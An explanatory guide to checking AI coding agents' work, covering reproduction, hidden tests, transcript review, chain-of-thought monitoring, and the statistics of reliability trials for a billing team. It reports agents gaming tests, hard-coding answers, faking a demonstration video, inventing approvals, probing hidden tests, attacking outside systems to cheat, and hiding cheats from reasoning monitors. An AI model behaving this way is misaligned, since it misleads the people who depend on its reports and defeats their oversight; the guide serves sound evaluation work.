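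These rates don't apply to ordinary work, because every problem in the experiments had a test that no honest solution could pass. But the billing team should still test agents in the arrangement it plans to use, with the same shared files and messages. It could also start a new session for each bug report. After seeing a cheat accepted, agents cheated on a second problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents whose first record was empty. A fresh agent given only the first agent's notes cheated 39% of the time.

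### Reproduce the result

The first check is to have someone other than the agent repeat the result. For the invoice bug, an engineer takes a clean copy of the old program, confirms that the total is wrong, applies only the agent's change, and checks the total again. The engineer should use the same environment as customers and ignore any video, log or test report the agent made. This is how Luu discovered the fake video.

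Repeating the exact case catches a false report but can miss a cheat. If the code is hard-coded to return 118 euros for one invoice, it will also return 118 euros when the engineer tests that invoice. The engineer should also test invoices with a different year, customer and amount.

Bugs that appear only occasionally are harder to check. If a bug appears in one attempt in five, a single clean attempt after the fix proves little. The engineer would need 14 clean attempts in a row, which an unfixed bug would allow only about 4% of the time (0.8¹⁴). Repeating a week of an agent's work may also be too expensive, but the engineer can repeat just the steps that the conclusion depends on.

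### Keep some tests hidden

The next check is to run tests the agent hasn't seen, as MirrorCode does. A much lower score on the hidden tests than on the visible ones suggests cheating or a fix that is too narrow. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, which would also keep many cheats out of the accepted examples.

Hidden tests work only while they stay hidden. METR's examples show that GPT-5.6 Sol could extract information about them during a task. The billing team should keep its hidden tests on a separate system and run them after the agent finishes. If the agent gets the results and tries again, those tests are no longer hidden, even if it never sees the test code.

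Better protection can stop one method of cheating but lead a model to look for another. Rogero reports that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at tasks in an early version of MirrorCode, using various elaborate methods to get at the grading criteria. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on tests they had been given. Testers therefore also need to limit an agent's access to other systems.

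A copied answer can pass every hidden test. The coding-tool company Cursor had a model audit 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-Bench Pro tasks. According to Rogero, the auditing model judged that 63% of the successful fixes came from finding a known solution instead of working one out. That makes the score a poor guide to how the agent would do on private code. In the billing program, a correct fix that the agent found elsewhere would still work, though the team might need to check its licence.

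Hidden tests can also be wrong, as the audits of coding benchmarks showed, so an engineer should examine a failure before concluding that the model cheated.

### Read a sample of transcripts

A *transcript* is the record of a run, including the agent's actions, the results and any reasoning it wrote down. It can show that the agent edited a test, looked up an answer or never ran a command it claimed to have run. METR uses models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs, and several people then review those runs.

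Reading runs at random finds common problems but often misses rare ones. If 2% of runs contain a cheat, a random sample of 20 has a 67% chance of containing none, and the team would need to read 149 to have a 95% chance of seeing one. The team can find cheats more efficiently by starting with runs that changed test files, finished surprisingly fast or succeeded where every earlier run had failed. Vaid's procedure also included a random 10% of the runs that the automatic detector had not flagged, to check for missed cheats. Flagged runs need checking too, because about one in five flags in the first experiment was a false alarm.

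*CoT Monitoring* (2025) reports that having one model read another's written reasoning to look for cheating could be far more effective than looking only at actions and outputs. OpenAI found that the weaker GPT-4o could monitor the stronger o3-mini this way.

A model can take a shortcut without mentioning it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally affected the model's written reasoning (figures quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*). Words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning during training, so anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought that the model was cheating less. But signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of cheats that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

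A comparable run without the penalty on reasoning showed no such fall in mentions of cheating, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The run was not part of any production model, so 36.4% is not an estimate for models on sale. Even at the start, about one cheat in nine went unmentioned, so reasoning that doesn't mention cheating doesn't prove that the work was honest. Readers should compare the reasoning with the files that the agent opened and changed.

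A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* (2026) reports that, in tests by Apollo Research, GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 did. It may have recognised tests less often, or it may have recognised them without writing that down. METR warns that if future models show much less bad behaviour, they may have learned to evade detection.

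### Ask a second agent to refute the claim

The last check is to give another agent the original bug report and the proposed fix, and ask it to prove the fix wrong. This request can ask for evidence a person can verify, such as an invoice whose total is still incorrect, whereas a request to "review" the fix invites a general opinion. The second agent should not see the first one's explanation, which might persuade it. The team should get the verdict directly from the second agent, since some agents in Transluce's sessions invented approvals.

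Luu found that having independent agents repeatedly check an alleged bug substantially reduced false alarms. Assigning the agents different viewpoints worked better for the same time or money, and adding "contrarian" agents helped further. He also had agents separately examine a video and the code that produced it, which would be a sensible check on a video like the one that fooled him.

The set-up can matter as much as the model. An acquaintance of Luu's spent a day sorting through security reports from Anthropic's Mythos model, many of them worthless. Luu used what he believes was a weaker model, with better checks, and knew of no false alarms in his results. This was not a controlled comparison.

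Two copies of one model may miss the same errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent people. Suppose a reviewing agent misses 20% of bad fixes. Adding a second reviewer with the same miss rate would reduce that to 4% if their mistakes were unrelated, but would leave it at 20% if they always made the same mistakes. Using a different model for the second review may help, as may having a person review the fixes that could do the most harm. An agent told to find faults may also invent some, so the team should ask for a runnable example of each fault.

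### Whether the prompt or the environment is to blame

A developer might reply that testers provoke much of this behaviour with impossible tasks and careless instructions, and there is good evidence for part of this. METR itself believes that prompts and task wording can influence how often a model cheats. In one of Vaid's experiments, 30 of 68 single agents cheated when told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that saw an empty record and weren't told this. Vaid attributes the difference to the sentence about acceptance, although only the second group worked in teams.

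Prompt instructions don't reliably stop a model from cheating, though. In 2025 METR tried different instructions on a task where a model cheated in 80% of attempts. Rogero reproduces the results. Adding "Please do not cheat" left the rate at 80%. The rate was 95% when the prompt asked for methods that the task's designer had probably intended, and 70% when it explained that the work would help Alzheimer's research. If each figure came from about 20 attempts, which would fit the round numbers, differences of 10 or 15 points could easily be chance. But none of the instructions came close to stopping the cheating.

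Newer models respond differently to being told not to cheat. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on an Anthropic report, reports that on coding problems that can't be solved honestly, this instruction reduced Claude Mythos Preview's cheating rate from 37.5% to 20.0% and Opus 4.6's from 45.0% to 37.5%. On impossible tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, the same kind of instruction reduced Mythos Preview's rate from 13.3% to 3.8%, while Opus 4.6's rose from 24.0% to 31.6%.

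*Why do models task game* reports that whether DeepSeek v4 Pro exploits a task depends partly on what it believes about oversight, credit for partial success and the grader's ability. The environment matters, seemingly because models respond to how likely a shortcut is to work.

The reply is therefore a good reason not to apply a benchmark's cheating rate to the billing team's work, but not to expect honest reports there, because the team's own tests will sometimes be wrong and its requests unclear. The team can make cheating less likely by repairing bad tests and telling the agent that "I could not fix this" is an acceptable answer, but it would still need to check the results. When Vaid added a note to the shared record admitting that the test was faulty, the share of GPT-4.1 agents that copied the cheat fell from 86% to 44%, but for GPT-5.6 Luna only from 95% to 81%.

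## Running repeated trials on your own work

The billing team has hundreds of closed bug reports and knows how each one should have been resolved. It can give some of them to an agent, check the results and count the successes. This measures the agent on the team's own code and customer complaints, which no published benchmark can do. But a fair trial takes care to set up, and luck can strongly affect the results of a small one.

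### Choosing the tasks

The team should draw recent reports from its backlog by a fixed rule, such as the last 50 it closed or a random 50 from the past year, because engineers who pick reports by hand will tend to pick clear ones. The sample should include complaints that turned out not to be bugs, because an agent that changes a correct invoice does harm.

The reports should keep the customers' original wording, including typos and missing details, because an engineer who tidies up a report has already done part of the agent's job. Wording alone can also affect how well an agent performs. Rabanser and colleagues had a model rewrite benchmark tasks the way real users type, with abbreviations and sentence fragments but the same meaning. Several models did much worse on the rewritten versions of open-ended questions, though most of them handled tool timeouts and changes in data format well.

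For each report, the team restores the program to its state just before an engineer fixed the bug. It must also remove the later history and any notes about the fix, or the agent may find the answer. Even experienced testers miss such leaks. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists several that Rabanser and colleagues found in their own harness. Each question was stored in the same file as its correct answer, in a folder the agent could open. Some agents also went directly to websites with copies of the answers.

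The same harness lacked a component for reading spreadsheets, so agents failed every task that included a spreadsheet. The researchers fixed these problems before publishing their final results. The billing team can catch similar problems by trying three or four reports first and reading the transcripts.

### Setting up the runs

Before the trial starts, the team should write down the model version, instructions, tools, permissions, and limits on time and money, and then keep them fixed. If any of them changes later, Pan and colleagues recommend retesting whatever the change affects.

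Costs also depend on the configuration. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays. With the same hosted model, they estimated that a run cost $0.08 in one harness and $1.86 in another. Most of the gap arose because the cheaper harness could reuse much more of the text the model had already processed.

To compare two models, the team should alternate their runs instead of testing one this week and the other next week. Vendors can change a hosted model at any time, and alternating exposes both models to similar conditions. Each run should start in a new session with a fresh copy of the program, so nothing carries over from earlier runs.

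The agent should attempt each report several times, because tiny differences can decide whether a run succeeds. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs in which a model had to change how Django splits long lists into pages. The model's reasoning was identical for the first 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. In the first run, the model looked in a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and broke the program. In the second, it searched a whole folder and solved the task.

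Bjarnason and colleagues had set the *temperature*, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero. Rounding errors and the way a computer groups requests can change a word even at this setting, which in theory should give the same output every time. Setting the temperature to zero therefore doesn't remove the need for repeated runs.

A model's score can vary widely between runs of the same task. On an expense-reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a Qwen model scored 0.80 on its first run and 0.10 on its third. A Gemini model scored 0.10 on its first two runs and 0.70 on its third. A buyer who saw only the first runs would have preferred Qwen, but seeing only the third runs would have reversed that choice.

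### Reviewing the results

The reviewers should judge some human fixes along with the agent's, without knowing which are which. The human fixes show how strict the reviewers are, and the team can adjust for that, as METR did. Old fixes are easy to find, but a few newly written ones would be better because engineers may remember the old ones. For the same reason, nobody should review their own work. Someone outside the review should put all the fixes in the same format, remove names and shuffle the order.

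Fifty reports with three runs each produce 150 fixes. At 15 minutes per fix, reviewing them all would take nearly a working week. The team can instead run its hidden tests on all 150 and review by hand one randomly chosen run per report, plus about 15 fixes written by people. This review would take about 16 hours. A model could grade the rest, but only after the team has measured its errors on fixes that engineers have already judged.

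Reviewers should check whether a run followed the rules before considering how good its result looks. In the main experiment by Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, the agent broke the rules about data in ten of 312 runs, for example by training the program on flights meant only for checking. Those ten runs included the seven highest scores.

For each bad fix, the reviewers should also record what would have happened if the team had accepted it. Rabanser and colleagues give broken rules a severity of 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high, and use the worst one in each task. They then calculate

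risk = share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations

An agent that makes a low-severity mistake, such as putting the wrong label on an invoice, in 10% of tasks has a risk of 0.10 × 0.25, or 0.025. An agent that deletes payment records in 2.5% of tasks has the same risk. The team could tolerate the wrong labels but not the deletions, so it should count severe failures separately. It could also replace the severity weights with the estimated cost of each mistake.

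The team should also record separately the cases where the agent recognises that it can't solve a report and hands it to a person. A plain pass or fail score would count these the same as wrong fixes, but handing the report over is useful, and Pan and colleagues count it as reliable behaviour.

### Measuring repeated success

*Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all k succeed. If an agent makes m runs at a report and c of them succeed, Bjarnason and colleagues estimate the two as

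pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k)/C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k)/C(m, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and is zero if b is larger than a. For example, five runs make ten pairs. If four of the runs succeed, six of the pairs contain two successes, so pass^2 is 60%. Every pair contains at least one success, so pass@2 is 100%. The score for the whole trial is the average over all reports.

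Bjarnason and colleagues ran several agents ten times on SWE-bench Verified. One agent, using the model DeepSWE-preview, solved an average of 34.4% of the tasks per run. Its pass@5, the share of tasks solved at least once in five attempts, was 52.9%. Its pass^5, the share solved in all five, was 15.5%. Pass@5 is the relevant figure for a team that can easily recognise a correct fix among five attempts, while pass^5 is more relevant to a team that will use whatever the agent produces.

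*Outcome consistency* measures how much the runs agree. Rabanser and colleagues calculate it for each task as

(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs that succeed, and average the results. A task scores 1 if the runs all succeed or all fail, and 0 if half of them succeed.

These measures separate the patchy model, which always solves the same eight reports in ten, from the erratic one, which has an 80% chance on every report. Over five runs, the two models should score as follows:

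| Measure | Patchy model | Erratic model |
|---|---|---|
| Average pass rate | 80% | 80% |
| pass@5 | 80% | 99.97% |
| pass^5 | 80% | 33% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |

The erratic model's pass^5 is 0.8⁵, or 33%, and its consistency is (2 × 0.8 − 1)², or 0.36. A real trial would usually make it look more consistent than that. The figure of 0.36 uses the true success rate, but in five runs the model will often succeed five times by luck, and those reports score 1. With n runs per report, the measured consistency averages

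(2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/n

which is 0.49 for five runs and 0.68 for two. The team should therefore compare consistency scores only when they come from the same number of runs.

Consistency scores published before Rabanser and colleagues corrected their formula aren't comparable with the current ones. The first formula gave zero to every task with mixed results, even one with four successes in five trials, until four readers pointed out the mistake.

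A high consistency score can also mean that an agent fails consistently, so the score is meaningful only alongside the pass rate. The least accurate of the 15 agents on Princeton's tracker gets 16.7% of tasks right, but its outcome consistency is 0.80, higher than that of ten other agents.

### Measuring whether an agent's confidence is useful

If an agent can identify its doubtful fixes, the team can check those most closely. To test this, the team asks the agent after each run how confident it is, from 0 to 100%, that its fix is correct. Rabanser and colleagues used this method because people who rent a model usually can't see its internal probabilities. The team then uses three measures to compare the agent's answers with what the reviewers found.

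*Calibration error* is the average gap between stated confidence and actual success. The team sorts the runs into groups with similar confidence and calculates

sum over groups of (share of runs in the group × |average confidence − success rate|)

*Discrimination* is the chance that a successful run has a higher stated confidence than a failed one. The team compares every success with every failure and counts how often the success has the higher confidence. Princeton's *Methodology* counts ties as half, so an agent whose confidence carries no information scores 0.5, and one whose successes always have higher confidence than its failures scores 1.

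The *Brier score* combines the two qualities. It is the average of

(confidence − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Lower is better. Rabanser and colleagues subtract both the calibration error and the Brier score from 1, so that higher is better in their results.

Suppose two agents each fix eight of ten reports correctly. One always states a confidence of 80%. The other states 95% for the eight good fixes and 30% for the two bad ones.

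| Measure | Always 80% | 95% or 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.10 |
| Discrimination | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.02 |

The agent that always states 80% is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which fixes to check. The other agent is less well calibrated, but it rightly gets a better Brier score, because the team could find both bad fixes by checking only those with low confidence.

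Calibration is hard to measure in a small trial. If an agent is right 80% of the time when it states 80% confidence, its success rate in a group of ten such runs will still typically be off by 13 percentage points. With only 50 runs, it is therefore better to group them into two or three broad confidence ranges than ten narrow ones.

### What the Princeton study found

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University used these measures together on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. One of their two benchmarks, GAIA, has 165 questions that require an agent to search the web, read files or run code. The other, τ-bench, simulates customer service at an airline, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the rest. They ran every task five times under normal conditions and also ran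 versions with reworded instructions, altered data formats and tool failures.

Calibration clearly improved in the newer models, especially Anthropic's. The newest models also broke fewer rules on τ-bench. The most common violation across all the models was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which would worry a billing team.

Outcome consistency improved little. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action each time but take them in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task. Discrimination, which measures how well an agent's confidence separates its good answers from its bad ones, generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. The most accurate agent on the tracker gets 80.0% of tasks right, but its discrimination is 0.54,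 barely better than chance.

The study's main conclusion, that reliability has improved much less than accuracy, depends partly on how the overall reliability score is calculated. Accuracy on the tracker ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. But even the least accurate agent scores 0.92 for robustness, because that measure compares an agent's results under difficult conditions with its own normal results. Agents also get credit for failing consistently. Weak agents therefore start with high scores that leave little room for improvement. The individual measures are better evidence, since a discrimination score of 0.54 is poor regardless of how the overall score is calculated.

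The study has other limits. It ran each benchmark with a single harness and used GPT-4o to judge which rules the agents had broken. It used only 26 τ-bench tasks, so a pass rate on them has a standard error of up to 10 percentage points. Models that allow a temperature setting ran at zero, which may have made some agents look more consistent than they would be in normal use. The newest model tested dates from May 2026, so the results don't cover GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. The study's methods are more useful to the billing team than its rankings.

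The researchers also compared the 26 sound tasks with the full set of 50. Most agents looked better calibrated on the sound tasks, because faulty answer keys had made confident, correct agents look overconfident. The team should check its grading before it concludes that an agent is overconfident.

### Whether reliability needs its own measurement

Rabanser and colleagues argue that capable models still need a separate measure of reliability unless they are perfect or very nearly so. A model with a 95% chance of success on each report gets five runs in a row right only 77% of the time.

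The objection is strongest for consistency. At an average pass rate of 99%, outcome consistency can't be lower than 0.96, so measuring it adds almost no information. But a 99% pass rate doesn't show what happens in the other 1% of cases, or whether the agent copes with wording that the test didn't include. As agents improve, the billing team can spend less effort measuring consistency and more looking for severe failures.

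Another objection is that consistency isn't always desirable. Rabanser and colleagues agree that a brainstorming tool should produce different ideas each time, and that an agent that tries different approaches may get past obstacles that stop a more rigid one. They suggest leaving out any measure that conflicts with the user's purpose.

Variation is also useful when a team can pick the best of several results. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka scored each flight-delay program by the chance that it ranks a late flight above a punctual one. The agents' starting program scored 0.7148, and the median result of a single attempt was 0.7412. Taking the best rule-abiding result of three attempts raised the median to 0.7493. This worked because the agents had an automatic score that closely matched the score on hidden data. The billing team has no such score for judging whether an invoice is clear.

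For bug fixes, the team can accept different methods between runs as long as the invoice total is right every time. It should therefore measure how consistent the outcomes are and ignore the order in which the agent opens files.

### How small trials mislead

Suppose the team tries two models on 50 reports each, and one model fixes 80% while the other fixes 70%. The standard error of the difference, calculated as for benchmark scores, is 8.6 percentage points. Two equally good models would differ by at least 10 points about one time in four, so this difference could easily be due to chance.

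Giving both models the same 50 reports helps because the team can then look only at the reports where their results differ. If the models fix 40 and 35 reports, the evidence is clearest when the higher-scoring model fixes everything the other does, plus five more. Even then, two equally good models that differed on five reports would split them five to nil, in one direction or the other, one time in 16. An eight-to-three split would be much weaker evidence.

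Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka use a standard approximation for how large a trial has to be:

number needed for each option = 16 × variance ÷ gap²

To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two models on pass or fail results, a trial needs about 16p(1 − p)/d² reports per model, where p is the average of the two pass rates and d is the difference between them. Detecting a gap between 80% and 70% takes about 16 × 0.1875/0.1², or 300 reports per model, which is seven and a half months of the team's bug reports. Detecting a gap between 80% and 40% takes only 24. The team should decide beforehand how large a difference would change its choice. If that is 10 points, a trial of 50 reports probably won't detect it, and the team may as well choose the cheaper model.

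Rare failures are even harder to measure. By the same 3/N rule as for random tests, an agent that causes no severe failure in 60 independent runs could still have a true rate of about 5%, which would mean two severe failures a month at 40 reports a month. Repeated runs of the same report may not be independent. If the team ran 12 reports five times each, and severe failures depend entirely on the report, it learns no more than it would from 12 runs, and the true rate could be as high as 22%.

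Luck also affects measures other than pass or fail. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu tests "caveman mode", a set of instructions that makes an agent write in very short phrases. Its fans said that it cut costs without reducing quality. Luu had GPT-5.5 speed up a piece of code, with and without the instructions, and compared the averages as the number of runs grew:

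| Runs of each | Speed with caveman mode | Speed without | Cost with | Cost without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.027 | 0.987 | $12.10 | $23.10 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | $12.45 | $40.38 |
| 50 | 1.03 | 1.01 | $17.97 | $24.21 |

Caveman mode appeared to cut costs by 69% after two runs, but the saving was 26% after 50. The difference in speed was still uncertain, because its standard error was about 0.015 if both versions varied equally. Speed is measured relative to the original code, so 1.0 means no improvement.

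Luu also tried several GPT models at different effort settings on this task. The best combination of model and setting averaged 1.055 and the worst 0.986, a gap of 0.069. But runs of GPT-5.5 at a single setting, with the same instructions, had a standard deviation of 0.075, which is larger than that gap. Someone who tried each combination once could easily have ranked the worst above the best.

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found the same thing in their experiment, which ran six combinations of harness and model 52 times each. The average scores of the best and worst combinations differed by 0.0095, and the typical standard deviation between runs of one combination was 0.0107. When they compared two harnesses on the same model using three runs of each, the weaker harness scored higher 28–44% of the time, depending on the pair, compared with 50% for a random pick.

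Variation between runs also affects large benchmarks. Bjarnason and colleagues ran agents ten times each on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks and found that an agent's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. With typical variation, detecting a two-point improvement would take about nine full runs of each agent, and a one-point improvement would take 36. They tested only openly available models, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against treating the range as universal. A team should measure the variation in its own trial before it treats a small difference as an improvement.

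### Why more runs don't replace more tasks

Luu's 50 runs gave a fairly precise answer for one task, but the answer was different for others. He calculated a 96% probability that caveman mode improved the results on the first task, but only 17% on a second optimisation task and 4% on a task that involved writing a program to play a card game. Running the first task 500 times would have made him more certain of a conclusion that didn't hold for the other two. He spent only about 15 seconds describing each task to an agent, so the tasks are a rough basis for judging caveman mode, but they show how much the choice of task matters.

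Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka saw a similar effect when only the data changed. The agents had tuned their programs using flights from 2005 and 2006, and on flights from 2007 the programs kept only a third of their improvement over the original. Repeated runs on the 2006 data could not have revealed this drop.

The effect of adding runs or tasks can be calculated. If a trial has T tasks with K runs each, the standard error of the pass rate is

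√((B + W/K)/T)

B is the variation in success rates from task to task, and W is the average variation between runs of the same task. Extra runs reduce only the part that comes from W, while extra tasks reduce both parts. At a pass rate of 80%, B and W add up to 0.16. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, about 78% of the variation was between tasks. With that share, a budget of 200 runs gives these results:

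| Tasks | Runs of each | Standard error of the pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 2.8 points |
| 100 | 2 | 3.8 points |
| 40 | 5 | 5.7 points |
| 10 | 20 | 11 points |

Running each of 200 reports once gives the most precise pass rate, but it can't distinguish the patchy model from the erratic one. Running each report twice is enough to tell them apart, because the erratic model's two runs would have different outcomes on about 32% of reports, while the patchy model's runs would always agree.

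If the billing team has only 50 suitable reports, running each three times instead of once lowers the standard error from 5.7 points to 5.2. Adding another 50 reports and running all 100 once would lower it to 4.0. Repeated runs are still useful because they show which reports the agent fails every time. If most of those involve dates or tax exemptions, the team should confirm the pattern on new reports and, if it holds, keep that kind of work for its engineers.

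## Deciding what to delegate and how much to check

A trial gives the billing team a pass rate for its own work, but the team still has to decide which bug reports to delegate and which fixes to read before accepting them. Many people make both decisions by feel. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu describes asking people he trusts, none of them at AI companies, how they judge a new model. He reports that they generally rely on their own impressions and the impressions of others doing the same.

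### Impressions, favourite prompts and leaderboards

Some published reviews rest on impressions. In *Vibe Check*, Parrott and Shipper (2026) called Fable 5.1 "Fable for everyone" and described the previous model as powerful but slow and hard to understand. A reviewer can notice things that few benchmarks score, such as whether a person can follow what the model writes. But a team can't use such a review to work out how often the model will fail.

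In *Why you should maintain a personal LLM coding benchmark*, the programmer ezyang recommends collecting test tasks from one's own work rather than relying on a favourite prompt, such as asking for an animation of a ball inside a rotating hexagon. Whenever a leading model fails a request, ezyang considers adding it to a personal benchmark, along with an automatic test. The tasks are then relevant and about the right difficulty.

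Such a collection is biased against whichever model was in use while it grew. Suppose an old model and a new one each have an 80% chance of handling any request. The old model has failed every task in the collection once, while the new one will pass about 80% of them, which looks like a large improvement. For a fair comparison, the team has to rerun the old model, which will also pass about 80%.

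Managers often choose a model by its leaderboard rank. Microsoft's *What AI benchmarks are not telling you* (2026) describes companies that require everyone to switch to the top-scoring model. If the work then gets worse, nobody suspects the switch, because the new model "scored higher on the benchmark."

Impressions are unreliable partly because results vary so much from run to run. Max Bittker, whose start-up builds training tasks for models, told Luu how easy it is to be amazed by a new model and then discover that the old one was still running.

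### When a benchmark and experience disagree

Luu found that Anthropic's Opus models invented bad explanations more often than OpenAI's GPT models, although two benchmarks suggested the opposite. In one, Opus 4.8 detected false information 95% of the time, both overall and on software questions. The GPT models ranked below Qwen, Grok and Kimi. Even the people he asked who prefer and mainly use Claude agreed with him.

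Luu offers three possible explanations. The benchmarks may measure a different kind of making things up, he and the few people he asked may have been unlucky, or they may have used Opus badly. He favours the first, which is plausible because spotting a false statement in a question is a different skill from admitting that the cause of a bug is still unknown.

Luu saw a similar reversal when he had agents write programs that play a card game. Opus did substantially better on a small version of the task that used a single prompt and cost around $10. When he directed a longer effort to build a superhuman player, Opus kept producing justifications for nonsense, and GPT needed less prodding. Luu knew which model he was using, so his expectations could have affected his judgement. The billing team could check its agent for unfounded justifications by recording, for each fix, whether the agent's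 stated cause of the bug turned out to be right.

### What people hand over and how they check it

Surveys and usage records give a broader picture than one person's experience. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) describes a 2025 Anthropic survey in which 132 of the company's engineers and researchers said the work they give Claude is mostly low-stakes and easy to check. More than half said they could fully hand off at most 20% of their work. Because they work for the company that makes Claude, their caution is stronger evidence than enthusiasm would have been.

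Independent review seems to be rare in public projects. Hua examined 2,019 changes, most of them made with Anthropic's Claude Code, and found that the same person proposed and accepted the change in 95% of cases. No other account had approved the change in 90% of cases. The median time from proposal to acceptance was under half an hour. Many of these changes were to people's own projects, and those people may have read the code carefully before proposing it. The figures would be different at companies that require a second person's approval.

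Scientists also leave much of the output unchallenged, at least in the conversation. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic users of ChatGPT. The scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests, and more often when a request needed greater expertise. All three authors have ties to OpenAI, and the messages don't include any checks that scientists made elsewhere.

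People who use these tools generally believe they benefit. In a May survey by METR (2026), technical workers estimated how much AI had changed both the speed and the value of their work. The two can differ: someone who uses AI to build a report in one hour instead of ten is ten times faster at that task, but gains little if nobody needed the report. The median estimate of the gain in value among the 349 respondents was 1.4 to 2 times. METR is sceptical that the gain is that large, because it could not check the estimates against what respondents had produced.

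### Developers who felt faster but were slower

In a 2025 randomised trial, METR compared how developers believed AI affected their work with its measured effect. It recruited 16 experienced developers who regularly worked on large, popular open-source projects. They listed 246 real tasks from those projects, averaging two hours each, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Without random assignment, developers would probably have used AI on the tasks that suited it best, making it look more useful than it was.

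Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. A task that takes two hours without AI would have taken them 2 hours 23 minutes with it, but they would have thought it took 1 hour 36 minutes.

The trial is good evidence that skilled people can be wrong about whether a tool helps them. It is weaker evidence that AI slows developers down in general, because it involved only 16 people, who knew their projects unusually well and used tools from early 2025. The post *modelling variation in the metr uplift study* estimates that if other researchers repeated the trial, and results varied as much as they do in medicine and economics, the effect on completion time could range from a 55% cut to a 193% increase. The post puts the probability that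 AI slowed people down on average at 66–79%.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. In February 2026, METR (2026) reported these results alongside the original one:

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
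| Original developers who returned | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new estimates suggest a speed-up, but both intervals include zero. METR considers the data an unreliable guide to the true effect, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing without AI. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but would otherwise take 20.

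A trial can understate AI's benefit if developers hold back tasks that AI would speed up. Suppose ten tasks each take ten hours by hand, and AI halves the time for four of them but doesn't help with the other six. The true saving is 20%. If developers hold back two of the four tasks that AI speeds up, the trial covers eight tasks and finds a saving of 12.5%.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people from taking part. Some developers worked on other things while an agent was running, so their recorded times were doubtful. Others left tasks unfinished when they weren't allowed to use AI. METR now thinks AI probably speeds developers up more than it did in early 2025, but regards its data as only very weak evidence of how much.

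The developers' expectations may still have been useful for choosing tasks. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speed-up of 6% overall, but 12% on tasks that developers had predicted would be substantially shorter with AI. They made those predictions before they knew whether they could use AI. If this holds up, the billing team's engineers can help choose which reports to give the agent, but the team should measure the time saved instead of asking them to estimate it.

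### When a stronger model makes a difference

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoided the problem of withheld tasks by giving every participant the same task. METR randomly assigned them to use Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Each person had eight hours of active work to speed up a *fine-tuning script*, a program that gives an existing model further training. The Fable 5 group reached the Opus group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, making them 1.8 times as fast.

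The pilot had no group working without AI, so it measured only one model's advantage over another. It also used a single task with a precise measure of success, and the newer model's advantage could be much larger or smaller on other work.

Hua found that a model with a higher benchmark score had almost no advantage in ordinary work. On 12 June 2026, a US export-control order cut off all customers' access to Fable 5 for 19 days, and most of its users switched to Opus 4.8, which scores 10.8 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro. Hua compared 297 Fable 5 users with 8,908 developers who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. With Fable 5 available, the share of changes accepted within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher, with a 95% range from 1.4 points lower to 4.3 points higher. Five other model upgrades didn't raise the acceptance rate either.

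The measure had little room to improve, because projects had already accepted 92.7% of the Fable 5 users' changes before that model came out. Most authors also approved their own work, so the measure could not capture differences in quality that only another reviewer would notice. Hua suspects that people were mostly handing over tasks the older models could already do. That would also fit METR's result, because a program can nearly always be made a little faster, so a better model can keep finding improvements. The billing team should therefore expect an upgrade to help less with reports its agent already handles well than with those it fails.

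### A rule for deciding when to review

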